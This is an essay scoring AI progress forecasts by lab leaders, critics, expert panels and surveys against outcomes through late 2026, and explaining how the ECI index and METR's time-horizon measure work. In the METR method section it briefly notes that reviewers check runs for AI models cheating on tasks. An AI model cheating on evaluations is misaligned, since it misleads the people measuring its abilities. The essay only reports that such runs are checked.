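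The most natural reading is that the prediction covers everyone's code. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the software company JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about their previous month's work. On average, they reported that agents had written about 47% of their code, and that they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. The figures add up to 112% because people chose from bands such as 21–40%. Scaled back to 100%, AI had some part in about 76% of the code. Even if all of that counts as written by AI, the prediction was still false after 16 months, when the lateness ratio, measured against six months, had passed 2.6.

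A narrower reading of the forecast covers only Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined that reading a little over seven months after the forecast, drawing partly on private conversations with employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared software), with a minority of teams near 90%. Its guess was that the forecast would come true after 9 to 15 months.

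Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said "90%-plus" on a podcast that spring, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. But Anthropic's own published figure for May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, was "more than 80%" of merged code. Anthropic would probably have published 90% if it had passed that level. That would put Amodei's lateness ratio at about 2.3, or somewhat more if Rao was rounding up.

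The most generous reading counts every line of code that anyone's AI produces, including scripts that run once and are discarded. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) followed up on the forecast from a calendar reminder set a year earlier, when the forecast was expected to end up looking laughable. It says that 90% might well be true of the lines being written that day, because people were using AI to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. That change is interesting, but counting every line is a poor way to score the forecast, because a program can print a million worthless lines in a second.

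Amodei got the direction right under every interpretation of his prediction. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Amodei gave no probability. Redwood Research thought his words implied about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months, which would give a Brier score of 0.42.

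Amodei judged his own forecast generously. In autumn 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams" when the interviewer, Marc Benioff, pressed him. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot whether the forecast had come true. Its answer began with a grade of F, based on an estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code. Both verdicts are defensible because Amodei's covers only Anthropic's code, while the chatbot's covers all code. Redwood advised distrusting Amodei's offhand numbers and waiting for precise ones in official documents. The gap between Cherny's figure in January and the company's own in May supports that advice.

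### A moving date and a target

Musk has given several dates for when AI will outthink people. AGIRecord, a website that tracks such claims, quotes him in 2020 as expecting AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years". In April 2024 he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and thought it was "probably next year, within two years", according to Futurism's *Smarter Than Elon*. By December 2025 he was talking about 2026 (Gizmodo, 2025). In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human "by the end of this year" and would be "no later than next year", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*.

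Musk's remarks in April 2024 and January 2026 were 21 months apart. In that time his main date slipped by 12 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, and his outer limit slipped by 20 months, from April 2026 to the end of 2027. The outer limit was therefore almost as far off in January 2026 as it had been in April 2024. A forecaster whose limit moves this way is expressing a feeling that the event is near, and the specific date adds little information.

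On November 22, 2026, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). Even if he was right, his April 2024 forecast took 31 months to come true instead of about 20, a ratio of 1.5.

On October 29, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had set itself an internal goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", running on hundreds of thousands of chips. Kellogg (2025), in *automated research*, reproduces the opening of the post, including the line "We may totally fail at this goal." A goal is a weaker statement than a prediction, and Altman said OpenAI might miss this one, so it would be unfair to score him as if he had promised success.

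OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had not defined the term when he stated the goal, and OpenAI's definition omits the chips he had mentioned. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

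OpenAI's data support its judgement that it met the target as it defined it. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. If "automated" means working alone for days, OpenAI missed the target. Its own reading is still defensible, because human interns also need plenty of correcting.

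### The critics and the reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5's cool reception in August 2025 led to a burst of claims that AI progress had levelled off. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, wrote that the technology "really isn't getting better" and noted that shares in CoreWeave, which runs data centres for OpenAI, had fallen 16%. He quoted Marcus, who said he didn't hear many companies say "2025 models are a lot more useful to them than 2024 models". Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh thought GPT-5 "might usher in the end" of increasingly complicated models.

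The critics' predictions were poor forecasts of AI ability. According to METR's analysis of Anthropic, the company's pace of progress doubled starting in October 2025, only two months after those predictions. The longest software tasks that Anthropic's models could complete grew from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later. The critics had judged the trend from one product launch, and a launch can disappoint because the company oversold the product.

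Marcus's own sentence is harder to score as wrong because it described what he had heard from companies and gave no date. The closest evidence is what companies were paying. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025. New customers account for some of that growth, but businesses seldom multiply their spending on a tool that has stopped getting more useful. Rovatsos's remark gets no score because he hedged it with both "possible" and "might".

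Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), argued that the field might be running into scaling limits, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". If he meant that larger training runs would soon stop producing better models, he was wrong, because GPT-4 arrived a year later and OpenAI's pretraining loss has kept falling since. He also argued that scaling alone would not produce genuine understanding. That claim has held up better, since reinforcement learning supplied much of the later gain, but people could disagree indefinitely about what counts as "genuine understanding".

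Gary Marcus predicts well when he is specific. He and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a set of tasks for a bet, including understanding a novel and writing long, bug-free programs. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of that year. jessicata scored the prediction as correct.

One of LeCun's predictions was clearly wrong. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. He said no text explains that the object moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". GPT-4 answered such questions correctly in 2023. Models also answered correctly when the objects and furniture were different, which weakens the possible objection that people had by then written about his example.

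His better-known claim is still open. He told the Big Technology podcast in March 2025 that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and that "it's not going to happen within the next two years". The deadline is March 2027. If a lab reaches human-level AI by then with the help of reinforcement learning, he could point to the word "just" and argue that the lab did more than scale up.

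Wilkins recalls that Bill Gates made a similar claim in 2023, when he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the approach had "reached a plateau". Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, so the claim came close to going against his own interest. He was probably sincere, but he was wrong.

### The claims side by side

Some optimistic forecasts did much better than Musk's. Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for eight hours by mid-2026. METR credited an Anthropic model with at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who now invests in AI companies, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and the Millennium Prize proof followed in September.

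| Speaker and date | Words | Deadline | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", "probably next year" | End of 2025 | Musk says it arrived in November; others disagree | Missed. Ratio 1.5 on his own word, otherwise higher |
| Musk, January 2026 | "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | As above | Pending |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | At last count, over 80% of Anthropic's merged code and about 47% of developers' code generally | Everyone's code: missed, ratio above 2.6. Anthropic's: missed, about 2.3. Some Anthropic teams: roughly right |
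| Altman, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Agents do defined tasks, often with human help | OpenAI's definition: met. Working alone for days: missed |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | METR's time horizon reached 16 hours or more | METR's tasks, half the time: met. Everyday research without help: missed |
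| Schmidt (investor), 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | During 2026 | AI has settled famous open problems | Proving hard results: met, or a few months late. Choosing which problems matter: unclear |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" | None | Pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8 | Scaling stops helping: wrong. Scaling alone isn't enough: partly right |
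| Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of the agreed tasks | End of 2025 | Settled | Correct |
| Marcus, August 2025 | Few firms find 2025 models "a lot more useful" | None | Ability and sales both rose quickly | Ability has levelled off: wrong. Usefulness has: probably wrong |
| Gates, 2023 | "reached a plateau" | None | Large gains since | Wrong |
| LeCun, January 2022 | "never gonna learn about this" | None | GPT-4 learned it | Wrong |
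| LeCun, March 2025 | "it's not going to happen within the next two years" | March 2027 | Leaders disagree about whether it has | Pending |

The optimists in the table were right about the direction of progress but often wrong about dates, typically by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. The critics who announced a plateau were wrong about direction and gave no dates to check. Forecasts about a measured quantity, such as task length, did better than forecasts about AI being "smarter". The optimistic forecasts for 2026 also did better than those for 2025, which is consistent with progress speeding up, but the table is too small to establish that.

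### Why claims about AGI resist scoring

In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Huang spoke openly of AGI having arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, while Musk's 2024 definition requires it to be smarter than the smartest person alive. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but by AGI he meant an algorithm as good as he is at proving theorems in a computer proof checker.

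AI has probably met Taelin's definition of AGI for some time, although his company missed his date. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition is unclear even for software, one of the jobs AI does best. Developers still write about a quarter of their code by hand, but that may only be because they haven't yet adopted tools that could write it. The answer under Musk's definition depends on whether a system that proves great theorems but still needs help with a day's research is smarter than the smartest human. If forecasters said "AGI by 2026" without defining AGI, both they and their critics can now choose a definition that supports their side.

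TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman himself calling the word "hugely overloaded" and saying that he preferred to aim for an automated researcher by a fixed date. That target is an improvement if someone defines "automated researcher" before the date arrives.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 comes with a fairly detailed definition, but people could still disagree about whether a system meets its Nobel Prize standard "across most disciplines". In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expected Anthropic's forecast to be proven clearly false by the middle of 2027. Redwood also made its own predictions for early 2027, which readers will be able to grade alongside Anthropic's. They include systems that usually succeed at a full day of a research engineer's work and perhaps double the speed of research engineering.

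Forecasts about what people will say are easier to settle. Kevin Roose of The New York Times predicted in 2025 that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. The remarks in September come close, and Musk, who also runs an AI company, went further in November. Roose made a good forecast on a subject where most can't be graded, but a company's claim to have built AGI is not evidence that it has.

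### The older record

Researchers have made overconfident predictions about AI since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years later, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 4. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This has not happened after 61 years, so the ratio is already above 3. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later disputed the quotation.

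*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both say "about twenty years", their answers contain very little information about the actual date. Musk's outer limit also stays roughly the same number of years ahead of when he speaks, though the interval is shorter.

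Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', but the research group AI Impacts later found an error in that comparison, so it is safer not to rely on that finding.

### What published lists of failures leave out

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Musk has six entries, and Amodei, Altman, Simon and Minsky have two each. Only two of the 44 underestimated AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expected too little of it at chess in the 1960s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the era of deep learning to end by 2020.

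The list contains only misses, so it can't show how often anyone was right or whether optimists are nearly always wrong. Six failures would be a very poor record for Musk if he had made seven predictions, but an excellent one if he had made sixty. Keenable acknowledges that its entries aren't a census.

Requiring every entry to have an expired deadline also biases the list toward optimists' failures. An optimist's prediction that something will happen "by 2025" can be checked when that year ends, but pessimists are more likely to say "never" or "not with this method", which set no deadline. LeCun's GPT-5000 remark failed as plainly as any of Musk's predictions, but it doesn't fit the rule because it had no deadline.

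jessicata's collection includes successes, and she graded a failed forecast of her own, in which she had underestimated the models. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that she graded, nine failed or probably failed, and eight of those nine expected too much. That is a worse showing than the optimists have in the table above, but she warns of another bias. People who make striking near-term predictions are mostly people who expect AI to be impressive soon, and someone who thinks that next year will be much like this one seldom posts about it. Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid some of this by asking everyone the same question.

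Some lists also contain plain mistakes. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks Altman wrong for saying that AGI "could be" achieved by 2025, although the same row describes his language as equivocal. It also attributes to him the claim that AGI is a few thousand days away, but his remark was about superintelligence.

### How far to correct a speaker's next forecast

If Amodei's forecast about code took 2.3 times as long to come true as he allowed, that one result would not justify multiplying the timeline of his next forecast by 2.3. Even ten results would leave a lot to luck. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run will still get four or more out of ten wrong about one time in eight.

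A sensible compromise mixes the speaker's own ratio with the average for similar speakers, and gives the speaker's own record more weight as it grows:

$$\ln r = w \ln r_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\ln r_{\text{group}}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

Here n is the number of the speaker's forecasts that have been scored, and the 4 is a judgement about how quickly to trust an individual record. Suppose that lab leaders' dated forecasts take on average 1.5 times as long as promised to come true, a guess consistent with the table. Amodei has one scored forecast, with a ratio of 2.3, so w is 0.2 and his corrected ratio is about 1.6. Applying that ratio to his February 2026 hunch that a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away gives about 1.6 to 4.9 years, or roughly autumn 2027 to the start of 2031.

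That correction is modest, and even so it is uncertain. The forecast about code depended on programmers' habits as well as models' ability, and habits change more slowly. The ratio also comes from 2025. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has since doubled in speed, a correction based on the slower period will put the new date too late. We would apply a larger correction to Musk's dates for superhuman AI, where the limit has kept moving for years, and wouldn't take the precise year seriously.

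The critics' predictions can't be corrected in this way, because most of them gave no dates to multiply. Their record does justify assigning a low likelihood ratio to the next announcement that AI has levelled off, especially if it follows one disappointing product. Critics made such announcements in 2022, 2023, November 2024 and 2025, and large gains followed each time. The next one could still be right, and people who had seen four fail would be slow to believe it. Marcus's forecast about the agreed tasks included a number and a date, and a prediction of a plateau that also included both would deserve to be judged on its own merits.

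## How surveys and forecasting tournaments have done by comparison

Lab leaders' dated forecasts often took 1.5 to 3 times as long to come true as they had predicted. How bad that record is depends on how well other people forecast the same technology. Several organisations have collected AI forecasts from people who mostly had less to gain from the answers, fixing the questions and deadlines in advance and keeping every reply. Unlike the lab leaders, most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

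### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The tournament ended about a month before ChatGPT came out.

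By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. They included questions on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

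| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no predictions, these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But the four misses probably had a common cause, since language models were improving at almost everything, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

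The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, though not necessarily because they understood it better. They also expected faster progress in green technology, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when it does. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

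Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Cautious forecasts do well on such questions, but caution made forecasts about AI less accurate.

The median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. Comparing a published median with a single executive's forecast, such as Musk's, is therefore a little unfair to the executive, because many individual mistakes cancel out in the median.

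Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risks of the coming century, so being right about benchmarks is little reason to trust someone more about what happens by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

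### A panel that answers every month

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members new questions about AI each month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or think-tank staff. About a fifth worked in industry, so some had a stake in the answers.

Experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's proof came about a year later. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although it allowed 15 years.

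The panel's programming forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the results appeared. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one. The jump therefore looks larger than the change in what AI could do, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 five years early.

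Much the same happened the following spring with METR's time horizon. The panel used a stricter version, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. That figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

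*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's account of that survey, also covers AGI. Under the panel's demanding definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the 50% date to roughly 2057. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 uses a different definition, but that can hardly explain a gap of decades.

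Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' date. Since summer 2025, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They had been the more sceptical group in 2022, so they seem to have learned from being surprised by AI progress.

The institute's next survey, run in May and June 2026, was mainly about risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

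Panel results need as much checking as executives' remarks. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. Critics also noticed that the institute had reported these predicted percentages as the probability of each scenario. A panelist who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected 20% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for rapid despite giving it no chance. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

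### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as the 2022 survey, because the organisers invited authors from six leading publication venues instead of two.

Some respondents estimated when machines, without human help, could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, with ChatGPT released between the two. Other respondents estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the date for this question moved from 2164 to 2116, based on 774 responses.

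An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 the question about tasks produced a date of 2047, and the question about occupations produced 2116. That 69-year gap is much larger than the change in either date over a year. People who read "occupation" may have thought of judges and nurses, and of how long society would take to accept machines in their place, although the question was only about feasibility. Either date can be quoted as "what AI researchers expect" without misreporting the survey.

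The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. These choices matter most for a date like 2116, because some respondents gave probabilities only for years within the next few decades, and their probabilities for later years come from the shape of the fitted curve.

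Outcomes are known for some of the nearer milestones in the 2016 survey. A blog post from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gave the researchers' forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than answering 50% throughout, though its author called some of the verdicts subjective. The researchers had overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing programs and underestimated progress in language models. In 2022 they expected AI to take years to write a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months.

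The survey forecasts were even further off on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a newer round of the survey, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI reached that milestone in 21 months, which gives a lateness ratio of about 0.06.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked his own forecasts along with other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the title's conclusion favors his earlier view, but he also reports the forecasts he got wrong. As a LEAP panelist, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. AI reached 40%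 by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 6% next, while doubling gives 8%, then 16%, then 32%. Scores can't keep doubling because they are capped at 100%, but early on, assuming they will double is often more accurate.

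*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described an unusually fast route to superhuman AI. They keep checking it against events, and Todd cites their estimate that AI has moved at 70–90% of the pace they described. At that pace, something they expected after 12 months takes 13 to 17. That is a better record than most of the executives have. Some of the scenario's forecasts were too low. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

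Yearly surveys show how quickly forecasts change when a new model is announced. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted the year's results between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers.

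Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true at the time but that the models are now close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute also announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. Readers may soon be able to compare an executive's forecast with one from an AI system, although the executive's own company could be the one that built it.

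### The speed-up that METR staff did not expect

Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for 2026 on January 14. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative just a month later. METR designs some of the hardest tests of AI programming, so few people outside the labs were better placed to forecast this accurately.

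Even when the scores rose, outsiders had reason to doubt that research itself was speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, Todd thought it was too early to tell, partly because he shared Ord's doubt about Mythos's large training run. Researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

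According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected the acceleration it measured at Anthropic either. Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times, while METR's figures imply that AI made the company 1.6 times as fast. If he meant the same quantity, the extra speed was two to four times what he had expected. But METR said a figure as low as 1.3 wouldn't surprise it, so he may turn out to have been less wrong than the headline result suggests.

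Many of these forecasters worry that AI will advance dangerously fast, and they still guessed too low. Even *AI 2027* was too slow on this measure, since Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of its scenario.

### Which way the errors ran

Independent forecasters made their largest errors on difficult technical tasks. They were more accurate about how much people would use AI, and most accurate about its effect on the wider economy. Two executives' forecasts are included for comparison.

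| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI researchers: a famous open problem by about 2054 | September 2026 | Far too slow |
| Programming test | LEAP experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | Reached by early 2026 | Far too slow |
| AI companies' sales | Superforecasters: $90bn a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July | Too slow |
| Use at work | Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Somewhat too slow |
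| GDP and jobs | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | None | About right |
| AI-written code | Amodei: 90% within six months | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months | Too fast |
| Superhuman AI | Musk: probably by the end of 2025 | Disputed in December 2026 | Too fast |

The contrast between executives and independent forecasters may arise partly because they predicted different things. Amodei's forecast depended partly on programmers' habits, while the panels' worst misses were only about models' ability. If the panels had also predicted how much code AI would write, some members might have overestimated it too.

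Executives and panels rarely answer the same question, even when they seem to. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". LEAP asked its members when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. LEAP's condition is much harder to meet than Altman's, so both forecasts could be right.

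As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests reading a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". That fits the lateness ratios above, with exceptions in both directions. Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians, which Marcus had called "pure fantasy", was roughly on time. Anthropic's public estimate of its own research speed-up in August 2026 was too low. Among the independents, Todd now thinks his forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

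Earlier surveys underestimated the pace of AI progress, but it would be risky to assume that the next one will too. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025, and people who raise their estimates after every impressive model will eventually raise them too far. That had not happened by spring 2026, when Mythos nearly reached the LEAP panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed, even though the panel had months of surprises to learn from.

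## Measuring whether AI capabilities are growing faster or slower

Mythos's high score in spring 2026 could mean that AI progress was speeding up, or only that one model had done unusually well on one set of tasks. To tell which, a reader needs to know how the scores are calculated and how far off a single score can be. The two most quoted public measures are Epoch AI's index (the ECI) and METR's time horizon.

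### How the ECI puts models and tests on one scale

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Since 2024, all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%. Models can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Comparing GPT-3 with a current model therefore requires several tests of different difficulty and a way to combine their results.

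Epoch AI borrows its method, item response theory, from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θ, and each benchmark j has a difficulty b and a slope a. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 130 should score 12%. A computer finds the set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

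The formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 154 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. On the benchmark above, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.22, whatever its starting score. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

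A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch fits all the data together, so a new test can slightly change the scores of old models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's measure has a more familiar unit, human working time. The method has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The suite it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
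2. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

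The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7, it should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about half an hour.

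A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, and an employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

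### From doubling times to yearly growth

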